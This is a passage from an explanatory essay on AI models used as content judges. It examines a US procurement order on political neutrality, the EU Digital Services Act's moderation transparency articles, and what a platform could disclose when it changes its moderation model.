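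The order gives these critics some grounds for concern. It describes DEI as including the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it gives no examples of dogma from the right. A grader using that description as a rubric might mark down an accurate summary of research on unconscious bias, while another might treat the same summary as truth-seeking. The final GSA clause is less open to this objection. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that it leaves less room for political use than the earlier drafts, although an administration could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

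Federal purchasing can also affect people who never use a government chatbot, because companies may prefer to train one model for all their customers. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, says AI companies have to navigate the procurement rules. The effect is hard to isolate. Anthropic published its test four months after the order, but it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

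The argument from public money justifies testing the models, but it doesn't justify keeping the test secret. The best reason for secrecy is that vendors could otherwise train their models on the test questions. The government could prevent that by keeping the prompts confidential while publishing the rubric, the grader and the passing score. It could also have people from both parties check a sample of the verdicts, so that the administration in office would not decide alone what counts as neutral.

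### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The DSA lets platforms write most of their own speech rules but requires them to explain and report on how they enforce those rules. In the example of the invented platform, model A removed the post about an "infestation" at the border that model B would have kept.

Article 14 requires the platform's terms of use to describe its moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. Stating that automated systems check posts against the rules would probably be enough. The platform must also tell users about significant changes to its terms, but replacing model A with model B would not change the terms, even though it would reverse the verdict on 20,000 of every million posts.

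The same article requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' freedom of expression. This requirement is the closest the four articles come to regulating the choice of judge. If the platform's own trial showed such a large split and nobody read any of the disputed posts, a regulator could argue that the platform had not been diligent. But the article does not explicitly require platforms to run such a trial.

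When the platform removes the post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The platform has to identify the rule, explain why the post breaks it, and disclose whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision. The author would learn that an automated system classified the post as comparing people to pests. The platform would not have to reveal which system it used, or that another system had classified the post the opposite way.

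Article 20 gives the author a right to complain. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. The platform would therefore break the law if it sent the complaint back to model A and accepted its answer. The right to complain is the strongest of the four protections, provided that the staff do more than approve model A's verdict.

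Article 15 requires platforms to publish a report at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error. These figures can mislead because the article does not define an error. In the earlier example, authors appealed 900 of the 18,000 removals that only model A would have made, and reviewers restored 450 posts. The platform could divide 450 by 18,000 and report an error rate of 2.5%. But reviewers reversed half of the 900 removals they examined, so if the appealed posts were typical, the true rate for all 18,000 would be about 50%.

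A yearly error rate can also hide a change of judge. If a platform uses a model with a 4% error rate for the first half of the year's posts and one with an 8% error rate for the second half, it can report 6% for the year. Readers would not know that the newer model makes twice as many mistakes.

None of the four articles requires a platform to name its model, report that it has replaced it, or give error rates by political side. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 15 and 20. The DSA requires more of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report twice a year and break down their accuracy figures by language. They must also assess risks, such as those to free expression or elections, before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Regulators can require them to explain how their algorithms work and how the algorithms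 were tested. A regulator could therefore find out that a large platform had changed its judge, but the public might not.

### What an operator could disclose

An operator doesn't have to wait for a new law. Here is what a useful disclosure might contain for the invented platform:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge and version | Model A, March 2026 release, in use since 1 May, when it replaced model Z |
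| Rubric | The full speech policy and the rest of the prompt |
| Threshold | Removes posts that score above 0.6 |
| Second judge | Model B on the same 5,000 posts: 98% agreement, kappa 0.49; 90 posts that only A removes, 10 that only B removes |
| Error rates by political side | Harmless posts removed: 6% left, 9% right. Breaches missed: 12% left, 11% right |

The operator already has the first three items. They require no model weights or source code, which the American rules are also meant to avoid demanding. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.6 implies that the platform considers a wrongful removal 1.5 times as bad as a missed breach. An operator that fears spammers will use the exact threshold to evade removal could publish the ratio and give the threshold only to auditors.

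Grading 5,000 short posts with GPT-6 Sol as a second judge would cost about $6 at the prices in the HateDecide study. Outsiders would see from the results that model A is much stricter than model B, and the operator could publish some of the 100 disputed posts to show them why. The operator should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge, using the old model as the second judge.

Measuring error rates by political side takes more work, because people have to decide which posts break the rules, and the operator should disclose who those people are. The sample also has to be large. With 200 harmless posts from each side, a gap between error rates of 6% and 9% could easily be due to chance, but with 2,000 from each side it almost certainly would not be. Having three people spend two minutes each on all 4,000 posts would take 400 hours, which a large platform can do once a year. A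 small forum could instead write 100 pairs of posts that differ only in the group they attack, and publish how often the judge removes one post but keeps the other.
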